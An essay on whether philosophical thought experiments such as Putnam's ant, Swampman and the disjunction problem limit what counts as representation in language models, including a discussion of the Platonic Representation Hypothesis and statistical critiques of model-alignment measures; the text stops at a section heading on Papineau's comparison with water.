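# Do thought experiments about mental content limit what counts as representation in language models?

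## The question and the notions it uses

A representation is something that stands for something else, as a map stands for a city, a sentence for the situation it describes, or a thought for whatever the thinker has in mind. Philosophers who try to explain what makes one thing stand for another usually test their explanations on imagined cases. For example, they might imagine that ink falls on paper and happens to form the exact pattern of London's streets, and ask whether the paper represents London even though nobody drew the map. Philosophers now apply similar cases to language models, the systems behind chatbots, to argue that a model's words or internal states are not about anything.

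The researcher Steven Byrnes once argued about the coincidental map with another commenter on an online forum. The commenter was certain that the map is not a representation, just as a random string generator that happens to print someone's name has not referred to that person, and a cloud shaped like a face is not a portrait. On this view, the map differs from these cases only in being much less probable. Byrnes would not say whether the map is a representation, and asked the commenter to restate the question without that word.

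Byrnes reasoned that in a clear case of a map, many features of the paper match features of the city, the match comes from a process that tends to produce such matches, such as a cartographer's work, and people can find their way with the result. The coincidental map has the match and would get a visitor to Trafalgar Square, but it lacks the right origin. Byrnes thought that once someone has spelled this out there is nothing further to discover, just as nobody learns more about viruses by asking whether they are "really" alive. The commenter answered that the coincidental map plainly fails to represent the city, so it isn't a borderline case, and that a good definition of representation has to exclude it.

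So the two agree on every fact about the map but disagree about what the judgment "it represents nothing" is good for. The verdict on a case is the judgment that its inventor expects the audience to reach, such as this one.

Hilary Putnam described a well-known case similar to the map in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam wrote that most people, on reflection, would deny that the ant has drawn Churchill, since it has never seen him and did not intend to depict anyone. He concluded that resemblance is not sufficient for representation. It is not necessary either, because the printed name "Winston Churchill" refers to the man without looking like him. Only the first conclusion depends on the judgment about the ant, so a reader who thinks the ant did make a picture of Churchill can still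 believe that resemblance is sufficient, but has to accept that it is not necessary.

### Representation, vehicle, content and misrepresentation

A state of a system is a representation if it is about something and can be correct or incorrect about it. Its content is what it is about, or what it represents as being the case. Its vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content, such as ink on a map, the firing of a group of neurons, or a pattern of activation in an artificial network.

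Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, uses an adding machine to distinguish vehicle from content. Two physical states of the machine together cause a third. One mapping sorts these physical states into symbols, such as the numerals 2, 3 and 5, and a second mapping assigns a number to each symbol. The machine adds if the states that map to n and m always cause the state that maps to n + m. The physical states are the vehicles, and the numbers are their contents. Only the vehicles have causal effects, so an engineer could describe the whole mechanism without mentioning a number. That description would not explain why the second mapping is the right one.

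The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes the status question (what makes something a representation?) from the content question (what does it represent?). Ramsey (2016), in *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, similarly separates the job a state does as a representation from the content it has, and suggests that some apparently rival theories answer different questions. The verdict on the coincidental map concerns the status question.

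The standard example for content is a frog whose tongue shoots out when a passing fly switches on a state in its visual system. Occasionally a bee sets off the same state and the frog snaps at the bee. It is natural to say that the frog's state misrepresented the bee as a fly. But Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that if a state were simply about whatever causes it, the frog's state would be about flies-or-bees, and a bee would make it true. Nothing that triggered the state could make it false. Theories of content try to explain what makes a state a representation and what fixes its content. They spend so much effort on error because the difference between correct and incorrect representation is "arguably central", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* puts it.

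The usual repair is a family of theories called teleosemantics, which appeal to function. On these theories, the frog's state is about what it is supposed to respond to, given the history of selection that produced it. They allow for error, but Egan notes that their defenders have proposed at least three contents for this one state: fly, frog food, and small dark moving thing. Whether the frog made a mistake in snapping at the bee depends on which content the state has. It did if the content is "fly", but not if it is "small dark moving thing", since a bee is one. If the content is "frog food", the answer depends on whether bees are food for frogs.

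The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists room for error among several widely agreed requirements for a theory of representation. A theory should also allow for representations of things that do not exist, such as tree spirits. And it should treat representation as running one way, since a map represents London but London does not represent the map. This last requirement counts against the idea that resemblance is enough for representation, because if A resembles B then B resembles A. Someone who distrusts the verdict on Putnam's ant therefore has another reason to reject that idea, one that relies only on an ordinary example.

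Content can also be original or derived. A street map is about a city because people make and use it that way, so its content is derived. A state's content is original if it does not come from anyone's intentions or interpretation, and human thoughts are the usual example. Tree rings help to show the difference. A forester can read a tree's age from them, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that nothing in the tree reads the rings, so whatever the rings represent, they represent it to the forester.

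Both the text a language model produces and the states inside it might have content, but settling whether one does would not settle whether the other does. The word "Paris" in a chatbot's reply might refer to Paris because developers trained the chatbot on the writing of people who used the word for that city, even if no state inside the model is about Paris. Conversely, a researcher who found an internal state about Paris would still have to explain how the word in the reply gets its meaning. Some thought experiments are mainly about the text, such as the octopus test, in which an octopus learns to imitate human messages by listening in on an undersea cable.

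### How a language model is built and trained

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large set of simple computing units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network first turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and then revises these vectors layer by layer. In the dominant design, the transformer, a mechanism called attention updates the vector for each token with a weighted mix of information from the other tokens available to it. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", Millière and Buckner explain, attention lets the network connect "it" with "class". At the end the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next:

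P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

To produce text, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again.

Developers train such a model in stages. In pre-training, they have it predict each next token in a body of text and code that often contains trillions of words. A loss function scores the predictions, giving a higher loss when the model assigned a lower probability to the token that actually came next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

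Developers then fine-tune the model, first on example prompts with good responses and then on human rankings of its answers, so that it more often gives answers that people judge helpful, honest and harmless. In a further stage, they train the most advanced models to write out a chain of reasoning before answering, often by rewarding correct results.

The difference between the stages matters to anyone who thinks content depends on function. Pre-training rewards a model for matching text, whereas a reward for correct answers depends on something besides the next word in a document. Millière and Buckner also warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, that is all it does. This inference leaves out fine-tuning, and the goal of training doesn't fully describe the model that training produces.

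The candidates for vehicles inside a model are mostly its activations, the numbers the network computes afresh for each input, using weights that stay fixed after training. Researchers who study activations often speak of "features", a word that can hide the difference between vehicle and content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on interpretability, finds both uses within single papers. One influential paper on image classifiers uses "features" for items inside the network, joined by weights, and a few lines away for the dog heads that the network detects. So "the model has a feature for dog heads" can mean that a certain pattern of activation exists, which an experimenter can check directly, or that the pattern is about dog heads, which can't be established without a theory of content.

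### Two readings of a verdict

On the constraint reading, a definition of representation that contradicts the verdict on a case must be changed or dropped, however well it does elsewhere. The commenter in the argument with Byrnes took this view, arguing that a definition is bad if it makes the coincidental map a representation of London.

Stich (1992), in *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?*, describes much of the philosophical literature on content as a game played by this rule. One player offers necessary and sufficient conditions for a mental state to have a certain content. The other looks for a case in which the conditions hold but the state intuitively lacks that content, or the reverse. The first player then amends the definition, and the game continues until one player has nothing more to offer. Stich expects the player with the counterexamples to win. The game makes sense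 only if the players already know when the concept applies, even in cases they have never considered, without being able to state what they know. A defender of the constraint reading needs that assumption too.

On the evidence reading, a verdict is fallible data. A clash between verdict and definition lowers confidence in the definition, but how much depends on how reliable such verdicts are, and other considerations can outweigh it. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, points out that philosophers already treat verdicts this way in some fields but not in others. Suppose Smith has just signed the papers for a Ford that the dealer had no right to sell, and at the same moment, far away, Smith's grandmother dies and leaves Smith her Ford. Smith's belief "I own a Ford" is justified and true, yet it does not seem to be knowledge. Most philosophers took such cases to refute the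 definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, also has consequences that seem plainly wrong, but few people think a single case is enough to settle whether the theory is true.

Weatherson prefers the practice in ethics. A theory should fit most of our verdicts, but it should also be simple, have few unacceptable theoretical consequences, and pick out something theoretically significant. Strength on these other criteria can make up for not fitting a verdict or two. A faint verdict counts for less than a strong one, and many people give less weight to far-fetched cases, and the coincidental map is very far-fetched. A verdict also counts for less if someone can explain why we would be inclined to accept it even if it were false.

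An example with invented numbers makes the evidence reading more definite. Suppose that people consider some system and judge "it has no content". Suppose they would reach this judgment with probability 0.9 if the system really had no content, and with probability 0.6 if it did have content, perhaps because they tend to deny content to anything unfamiliar. Before hearing the verdict, you think it equally likely that content is absent or present. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is absent is now

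(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6.

The verdict has a probability of 0.9 if content is absent and 0.6 if it is present. The ratio of these two figures determines how much the verdict should change your view, and here it raises the probability that content is absent only from 0.5 to 0.6. If good independent evidence of content had led you to start at 0.2, the same verdict would raise that to about 0.27. A second verdict of the same quality, if it were independent of the first, would bring the probability from the even starting point to about 0.69. But verdicts on similar cases are probably not independent. Someone who denies that the ant drew Churchill and then denies that the ink maps London may be expressing one inclination twice.

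If people never judged that a system with content had none, the 0.6 would become zero and a single verdict of "it has no content" would settle the matter. Defenders of the constraint reading, which can look like this extreme case, would usually say that the verdict helps to fix what the word "representation" means, and so is not a measurement that could have been wrong. Byrnes's position fits neither reading, because Byrnes doubted that there was any further fact about the map for the verdict to fix or measure.

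Another ambiguity applies to both readings. A verdict on a thought experiment can bear on what representation is in general or on what one particular system represents, and arguments often slide from the first to the second. If the commenter is right about the map, then on the constraint reading a thing that matches London by pure accident does not represent London, so a match is not enough and origin matters somehow. Nothing follows yet about a language model, whose internal states are not accidental because training shaped them. Byrnes counted predictive learning among the processes that can give a map the right kind of origin, and the commenter allowed that some sort of optimization seems necessary for representation. The two could therefore disagree about the map and still agree about a trained network. Likewise, a verdict on Swampman, an imagined duplicate of a man that a lightning bolt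 assembles by chance, does not by itself settle what a trained network represents.

The slide also happens when the verdict is initially about a particular system. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table of stored exchanges. Most people deny that it is intelligent. Applying that verdict to language models requires the further premise that they work like the table, which is a claim about how they are built and what they do. Millière and Buckner cite evidence against this premise: language models memorize some passages word for word, but their capacity for memorization is limited, and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

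## The view that any concept of representation must respect our verdicts about cases

A hypothetical theorist claims that internal representations cause most illnesses. When colleagues ask what these representations are, the theorist points to viruses and bacteria, which do only what doctors already knew they did. The colleagues object that a virus doesn't represent anything. The theorist answers that "representation" is a technical term, so its ordinary meaning doesn't matter, and that the things it names do explain disease.

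Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, uses this example to show why such an answer fails. The viruses explain the illnesses, but not by representing anything, so the theory contains no representations and merely applies the word to germs. Ramsey believes that many theories in cognitive science have the same fault, and the strongest case for the constraint reading builds on his argument.

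We already know that maps, sentences and beliefs represent things and that viruses do not, and a theory of representation should explain how the things that represent do so. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, compares a theory that gets most of these examples wrong to a theory of water on which nothing that anyone thought was water is water. Even without a definition of water, we would conclude that such a theory was about something else, unless it convincingly explained how we could all have been so wrong. Ryder thinks we should react the same way to a theory on which we are usually badly wrong about what people think, such as the theory that every thought has the content that Bozo is a clown.

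A further premise is that psychologists who posit representations usually use them to explain mistakes. They might say, for example, that someone acted badly because of a false representation of the situation. Ramsey points out that only something close to the ordinary concept supports this kind of explanation. If a scientist introduced a technical notion of representation that left no room for error, we would conclude that the states in question had some other function, not that we had a new way to explain mistakes.

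The last premise is that almost everything counts as a representation once theorists ignore the clear cases. The AI researcher Allen Newell proposed that X designates Y, relative to some process, if the process takes X as input and its behavior then depends on Y. Ramsey notes that digestion sometimes takes beer as input, and how it processes the beer depends on what the drinker has already eaten. By Newell's definition, the beer designates the earlier meal. Another researcher defined a representation as any internal change that experience causes, and therefore thought the existence of representations was hardly worth disputing. By that definition, a stiff neck after a long flight is a representation. Such definitions make it trivially true that the brain works by means of representations, although the claim sounds like a discovery.

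These premises support less than the constraint reading claims. Ryder's comparison rules out theories on which we are usually and radically wrong, unless they can explain the error. A theory could pass this test and still contradict our verdict about one strange case. Ramsey also allows scientific notions of representation to depart somewhat from ordinary ones, and he doubts that the ordinary concept has a neat definition. He asks instead whether people would naturally describe what a theory's posits do as representing, and he admits that this depends on "a judgment call". The commenter who argued with Byrnes wanted to reject any definition on which the coincidental map represents London, which would take a stronger argument.

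Parts of the argument would also still hold if we changed our minds about the examples. If someone accepted that the beer designates the meal, Newell's definition would have one fewer counterexample. But digestion would then involve designation as much as thinking does, so a psychologist who wanted to know what is special about thinking would still need another concept.

### Ramsey's conditions on a theory of mental representation

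Egan finds at least five general conditions in Ramsey's book:

1. Mental representations should do a job sufficiently like the job of paradigm representations, such as words and maps.
2. Their content should be causally relevant to what they do in cognitive processes.
3. The theory should not imply that lots of clearly non-representational things are representations.
4. The theory should not presuppose capacities, such as understanding, that it ought to explain.
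5. The theory should not explain representation away, for example by reducing representations to "mere causal relays".

The comparison with words and maps relies on verdicts about cases, because it assumes that words and maps represent. The ban on counting too many things as representations also relies on such verdicts. We can tell that a definition includes too much only if we already know of something, such as the beer, that it wrongly includes.

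By contrast, the ban on presupposing understanding is about explanation, not verdicts about cases. If I explain how you understand a sentence by placing an interpreter inside your head who understands it, I then have to explain how the interpreter understands it. The demand that content be causally relevant is also mainly about explanation, because there is little point in mentioning a state's content if the content doesn't affect what the state does. This demand also has some support from common sense, since we ordinarily think that people act as they do because of what they believe.

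The ban on explaining representation away rests partly on our verdicts about cases. Ramsey imagines a biologist who says that some organ contains a pump but, when asked how it pumps, answers only that it absorbs a chemical. The biologist has described a sponge. The description may be accurate and may explain a lot, but it isn't a theory about a pump. Ramsey makes the same complaint about calling states representations when they merely pass activity along inside a network. The complaint works only if we share the verdict that passing something along is not representing.

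Egan rejects two of the five conditions. On Egan's view, we assign a content to a state partly as a convenient way to describe its causes and effects, so it would be backwards to expect the content to explain them. Egan also thinks that a successful explanation in simpler terms often seems to leave out the thing it explains. Biochemists explained life without a vital force, and it would have been a mistake to complain that their theory left out life.

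This is a good reply to the charge of explaining representation away, but it doesn't help someone who wants to ignore the clear cases. Biochemists gave up a belief about what makes living things alive, but they still count dogs and oak trees as alive and rocks as not alive. A theory of representation could likewise overturn our beliefs about how maps and thoughts represent, and still imply that they do.

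Verdicts about cases can also count against Ramsey's view. He counts as a case of representation a toy car that gets through an S-shaped tunnel because its rudder follows a groove with the same curve. Egan reports a critic's reply that, by the same standard, a key represents a lock. Ramsey could accept that result, change the standard, or find a difference between the key and the groove. Egan concludes instead that intuitions about such devices are "not dispositive" and that philosophers would learn more from how scientists explain seeing or grasping.

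### The disjunction problem

The frog that snaps at a bee has already raised a difficulty for the idea that a state is about whatever causes it. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, called this idea the crude causal theory, as *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's work, explains. According to the encyclopedia entry *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a 1984 paper of Fodor's gave the difficulty its best-known form, as the disjunction problem. (A disjunction is a statement or description with an "or" in it.) Suppose that a dog usually causes a certain state, D, in someone's visual system. The argument then goes as follows:

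1. According to the theory, a state represents whatever causes it.
2. Dogs cause D, so D represents dogs.
3. One evening, in poor light, a horse causes D.
4. By the theory, D represents horses in poor light too, so its content is "dog or horse in poor light".
5. A horse in poor light fits this content, so D is correct.
6. The same reasoning applies to anything else that causes D, so D is never incorrect.
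7. But a representation can be incorrect. Therefore the theory is not a theory of representation.

It seems absurd to call D correct because most people would say that the person mistook the horse for a dog. But even if D was about large four-legged animals all along, and the person made no mistake, the theory would still rule out every other mistake that anyone has made in perceiving or thinking. To keep the theory, we would have to take back all our verdicts of error, including those about our own past beliefs, which is the sort of massive revision that Ryder warns against in the comparison with water. The disjunction problem is much harder to dismiss than the coincidental map because it uses an everyday mistake and would remain if we changed our minds about any single example.

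The obvious repair is to say that D represents its most probable cause. Suppose that dogs cause D 90 times out of 100 and horses cause it the other 10. When D occurs, the probability that a dog is there is 0.9, but the probability that a dog or a horse is there is 1. D would therefore again represent "dog or horse", because "A or B" is never less probable than "A" alone.

Other repairs have similar problems. Ryder notes that if D represents whatever correlates best with it, then D represents something like dogs at close range in good light, because the best correlate will include ideal viewing conditions. A theorist could instead say that D represents whatever causes it when conditions are good, but good conditions vary with the object, since recognizing a tuba may take good light and recognizing a star takes darkness. The theorist would need to know what a state represents before choosing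 the conditions that are meant to determine what it represents.

The problem also arises without error. Thinking of a bone can make someone think of a dog without mistaking the bone for a dog, and the thought is still not about dogs-or-bones. Landau and Keren (2026) also point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that the light a dog reflects and the image on the retina lie on the same causal path as the dog. A theorist who appeals only to causes has no reason to say that D is about the dog and not the light.

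In 1987, Fodor added the condition that horses cause D only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing D, horses would stop too, but dogs would still cause D if horses stopped. Teleosemantics instead requires that D's function be to respond to dogs, and Landau and Keren favor an approach of this kind. Both conditions are meant to supply what causation and correlation leave out.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

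Landau and Keren apply the disjunction problem to a prominent claim about AI. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks grow more alike as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. They hypothesize that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the analogy, training data are the shadows, and the networks recover "ever better representations of the actual world outside the cave".

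By a representation, Huh and colleagues mean a function f that turns each input into a list of numbers. Two networks may use completely different numbers for the same input, so they compare relations among inputs. The kernel of a network is

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

where the brackets mean that we multiply the matching entries of the two lists and add up the products. It measures how similar the network makes two inputs. Kernel alignment is the degree to which the kernels of two networks agree. To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues gave one of them images from Wikipedia and the other the captions of the same images.

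Huh and colleagues mainly measure alignment by the overlap between nearest neighbors. Suppose a vision model places a photo of a beagle closest to photos of a wolf and a fox, and a language model places the beagle's caption closest to the captions for the wolf and a kennel. They share one neighbor out of two, so the overlap for the beagle is 0.5. The score for the two models is the average over all items. Huh and colleagues found that better language models had higher scores with vision models, although the scores reached only 0.16. With ten neighbors per item, that is an average of 1.6 in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, where k is the number of neighbors and n the number of items. For 10 neighbors and 1,024 items, this is about 0.01. A score of 0.16 is therefore well above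 chance but far below the maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise.

To explain why models should converge on reality in particular, they describe an idealized world made up of separate events. Each way of observing the world, such as taking pictures or writing descriptions, matches events to observations one to one and loses nothing. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. Under certain assumptions, such a network's kernel ends up equal, apart from a constant, to

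log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

which is high when observation a turns up near observation b more often than it turns up in general. Since every event has exactly one picture and one description, this quantity is the same for the pictures, the descriptions and the events. A network that learns from pictures and a network that learns from text therefore reach the same kernel.

Huh and colleagues admit that actual data are not like this. For example, words may fail to convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also say that an "event" in the proof could be any variable that indexes observations, "with no further physical meaning". On that reading, even the idealized proof establishes nothing about a world behind the observations.

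Landau and Keren object that none of this evidence determines what the networks' states are about. Alignment shows that two networks arrange inputs in similar ways. But two networks might both respond to horses in poor light just as they respond to dogs. They might both represent dogs and make the same mistake, or both represent dogs-or-dim-horses and make no mistake. Their alignment is the same in either case. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence fits a much weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts that models align, but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated.

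The objection depends on the verdict that networks, like people, can be wrong about what is in front of them. If we gave up that verdict and accepted the crude causal theory, two networks whose states have the same causes would represent the same things, and alignment would be good evidence of shared content. But no network could represent anything incorrectly, so it would make no sense to say that larger networks represent the world more accurately than smaller ones. Huh and colleagues want to say this. They write of convergence toward "a more accurate representation of reality" and suggest that larger models may produce fewer false statements. So they, like their critics, need a concept of representation that allows for error.

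They could partly reply by treating alignment as evidence of a common cause, without claiming that it fixes content. Models that learned from pictures agree with models that learned from text, and a natural explanation is that the pictures and the text come from the same world. I think this inference is reasonable, and it needs no theory of content. However, it only explains where the shared structure came from. Two newspapers that rely on the same news agency also agree, even when the agency is wrong.

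Gröger and colleagues also question the evidence on statistical grounds, showing that greater width and depth raise similarity scores even for unrelated networks. Besides neighbor overlap, researchers often use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all items, not only close neighbors. Wider networks, which use longer lists of numbers, get higher CKA scores by chance. Researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper networks, which have more layers, have more chances of a lucky match.

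To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the captions so that each image had a random partner, and recomputed the scores each time, including the step of picking the best pair of layers. This gave them a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score s then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if it is below the threshold. For instance, with a threshold of 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.17.

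They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbor overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to which, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

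Landau and Keren cite this result as a sign that their philosophical worry has practical consequences, but it supports them less than they suggest. Gröger and colleagues measured chance agreement between two networks, not chance correlations between a network's states and things in the world. Huh and colleagues relied mainly on the measure that held up, and, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out, they had reported only "a very weak trend" with CKA. Even if the networks' agreement about neighbors isn't due to chance, it doesn't settle whether they represent dogs or dogs-or-dim-horses.

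The statistical dispute also continues. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the correction itself can remove the CKA trend when researchers apply it to the best match among layers. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed middle or final layers instead, the trend with model size kept its sign. They conclude that convergence on overall structure "remains open".

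### Describing a concept and designing one

Requiring a concept of representation to respect our verdicts about cases makes most sense if a theory of representation should describe the concept we already have. But someone might want to design a better concept for some purpose, which philosophers call conceptual engineering, and it is not obvious why they should care about our verdicts. Andow (2020), in *Intuitions about cases as evidence (for how we should think)*, quotes Plunkett and Cappelen, who doubt that imagined cases help much here, since we can learn from our verdicts at best which concept we have, not which one we should have.

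Andow suggests that verdicts can also be evidence of what we want a concept to do. In one of his examples, someone attends an event in place of another person, and is just as tall and as witty. We might call the stand-in a representative, but they don't represent the absent person in the way that a sentence represents a situation. The usual reading is that the case refutes theories on which standing in for something is enough for content. Andow reads it as showing that we don't want a concept of content that applies to mere stand-ins.

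Andow is describing what philosophers do, not defending it, and he raises a difficulty for anyone who wants to defend it. If the verdicts express only personal whims, a concept that fits them is hardly worth having. But if there are objective standards for good concepts, it is unclear why our reactions to imagined cases should reveal them. As a middle position, he suggests that the standards come from the needs of a relevant group, such as scientists in a particular field.

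Researchers who study the insides of language models might want a concept that helps them predict when a model will give a false answer because it has the facts wrong. The case of the mistaken horse still matters to them, because they need to distinguish correct states from incorrect ones. The case of the coincidental map may not, since an accidental match would guide a model's answer as well as any other match. But if they also want to predict answers to new questions, they have a reason to care about origins, because a match produced by training is more likely to hold for those questions than a lucky one. For someone designing a concept, a verdict matters only as far as it bears on the concept's purpose, so a verdict that matters for one purpose may not matter for another.

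Ramsey would reply that we can't answer an old question by introducing a new concept. If someone defined consciousness as electrical activity, it would follow that machines can be conscious, but that wouldn't satisfy anyone who had wondered whether they could be. Ramsey would be right, but people who design concepts can still introduce a new one as long as they don't present what they find with it as an answer to the old question.

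The same limit applies to engineers. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that machine learning researchers sometimes call any intermediate pattern of activation a representation, whether or not it has a clear role in carrying content. Landau and Keren do not object to this usage. An engineer who reports that two networks have similar representations, or compresses a representation to half its size, needs only lists of numbers. Those lists are not enough to conclude that a network has an accurate picture of reality, or that it represents a user's age wrongly. Even an untrained network computes a function from inputs to lists of numbers, which is all Huh and colleagues' definition requires, but that function is not yet correct or incorrect about anything.

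On this view, verdicts about cases constrain only those whose conclusions depend on the richer concept. The disease theorist could harmlessly call viruses representations, and would go wrong only by concluding that a patient fell ill because a virus had misrepresented something. In practice the two uses may be hard to separate. Williams and colleagues suspect that researchers choose the word "representation" because they already assume that the patterns encode information the network can use. Researchers who assume this are relying on the richer concept, so they can't defend their usage by saying that the word is only a technical term.

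## The view that science fixes the concept, and the dispute over Swampman

Some philosophers think we should find out what representation is in much the same way that chemists found out what water is. Chemists studied samples and discovered that water consists of H₂O molecules, rather than asking people which liquids they would call "water" in imagined cases. Psychologists and neuroscientists already use representations to explain how animals find their way home, recognize predators and remember where food is. On this view, a representation is whatever plays this role in their explanations, and we can't reject what they discover about it because of a judgment about an imagined case. Much of the argument over this view concerns Swampman, an imagined man who forms by accident in a swamp.

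### Davidson's case and the argument against teleosemantics

The philosopher Donald Davidson described Swampman in a 1987 thought experiment. Davidson imagines that he is standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks out of the swamp, seems to recognize Davidson's friends, answers their greetings in English, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

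Davidson thought Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds he makes. Swampman can't recognize Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and he never learned the word "house" in a situation that would give it a meaning. Davidson accepted that a creature created by accident could come to have thoughts, but it would need time to build up a history of dealings with the things around it. He also had other reasons for tying content to history. For example, we could not discover what people's words mean if the words had no regular connection with the things that cause people to use them. Davidson wrote that these reasons required no science fiction, so someone who rejects his verdict on Swampman still has to answer them.

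Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, had imagined a similar accident in 1984, in which stray molecules come together to form your exact double. She also concluded that the double would have no beliefs, hopes or fears. In *On Swampkinds* (Millikan 1996), she explains that Davidson was concerned with Swampman's lack of a personal past, whereas she was more concerned with his lack of ancestors.

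Later philosophers turned the case against teleosemantics by reaching the opposite verdict. Ryder, in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, reports from an informal survey of colleagues that Swampman was their main reason for not accepting the theory. Their argument goes as follows:

1. According to teleosemantics, a state represents something only if the state, or the mechanism that produces it, has a suitable history of selection.
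2. When Swampman first appears, none of his states or mechanisms has such a history.
3. So if teleosemantics is true, none of his states represents anything.
4. But some of his states do represent things.
5. Therefore teleosemantics is false.

Premise 4, the verdict, is more plausible for some contents than for others. Few people would insist that Swampman can think about Davidson's mother, whom he has never met. But Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, grants that it seems odd to deny that such a creature can represent the wetness of the water it is standing in. One participant in an online exchange, *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, similarly imagines a copy who complains about the swamp's smell, and finds it natural to say the copy is thinking about the swamp.

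The verdict seems even harder to give up when a moral question depends on it. Papineau (2001), in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, recalls that a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Papineau first answered that they might be conscious even if they had no beliefs. But most people think that cows are conscious and eat them anyway. It seems to be worse to kill a person than a cow because people make plans and form relationships, which require representations.

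Other cases can be used to defend teleosemantics. Ryder describes one from Fred Dretske, another defender of the view, in which a whirlwind assembles an exact copy of Dretske's Toyota Tercel. The needle on the copy's gas gauge moves as the tank empties, but nobody made the gauge to show how much gas is left. Dretske expected people to agree that the gauge does not represent the gas level, and then to say the same about Swampman's states. On the evidence reading, the verdict on the gauge would weaken the case against teleosemantics. On the constraint reading, someone who judges that Swampman's states represent things but the gauge does not needs a theory that treats the two differently.

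### Real kinds

Millikan first considers whether the dispute is only about words. William James described campers who walked around a tree while a squirrel on its trunk kept moving so that its belly always faced them. Did they go around the squirrel? They were north, east, south and west of it in turn, but never behind it. Going around something usually involves both, so ordinary usage doesn't settle what to say when only one happens. Thoughts also have several features that usually occur together: an evolutionary past, a personal history of learning, certain wiring in the brain, and dispositions to respond to particular things. Swampman has the wiring and perhaps the dispositions, but he has no evolutionary past or history of learning. Maybe we can simply decide whether to call what he does thinking.

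Millikan adds that scientists need categories that let them generalize. She calls such a category a real kind. Its members are alike in many ways, and for a good reason, so someone can learn about most of them by examining a few. A student can learn about sulfur from one sample because all sulfur has the same inner structure. The student can also learn about frogs by dissecting one, but in this case it is because frogs inherit copies of the same genes and selection removes most harmful mutations. For Millikan, the essence of a real kind is whatever explains why its members are alike.

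By this standard, Davidson and Swampman belong to the same real kind. Their bodies have exactly the same structure, so we could learn from Swampman that Davidson speaks French with an accent and will play the piano if someone persuades him. You and Davidson also belong to a real kind, the human species, because of your common descent. But Millikan argues that no real kind includes both you and Swampman, except the kind that includes every physical object.

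Millikan accepts that because humans salivate, Davidson probably does, and so Swampman probably does too. But she says this inference is only a matter of logic, because we have stipulated that Swampman is a copy of one particular human, and nothing about humans in general explains what he is like. Nor do all possible swamp people form a kind, since we could turn any of them into an elephant or the Eiffel Tower by changing a few molecules at a time, with no natural place to stop.

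She then argues that Swampman "thinks not at all". An organ's function depends on its history, so Swampman's brain has no function, and thinking is no more its purpose than making good soup for cannibals. Nothing determines whether he is using it correctly, so he thinks neither truly nor falsely.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the account of real kinds alone. An intelligent alien would not be human either, but that wouldn't show that it couldn't think. Millikan also needs the premise that correctness depends on a history of selection or something like it, and anyone who believes that Swampman can make mistakes will reject this premise.

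Other teleosemanticists rely less on generalization. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, proposes that philosophers look at successful explanations in psychology and neuroscience and ask what content must be like for those explanations to succeed. Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, finds a reply to the Swampman argument in Shea's later work. According to this reply, we should give up our intuitions about which kinds Swampman belongs to if they conflict with what those kinds must be like to play their role in science. Scientists use the concept of representation to explain patterns among actual animals, and Swampman isn't part of those patterns. Richmond also notes that Swampman might not have representations even if scientists would explain his behavior in terms of them, just as traffic isn't a fluid even though engineers model it as one.

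### Papineau's comparison with water

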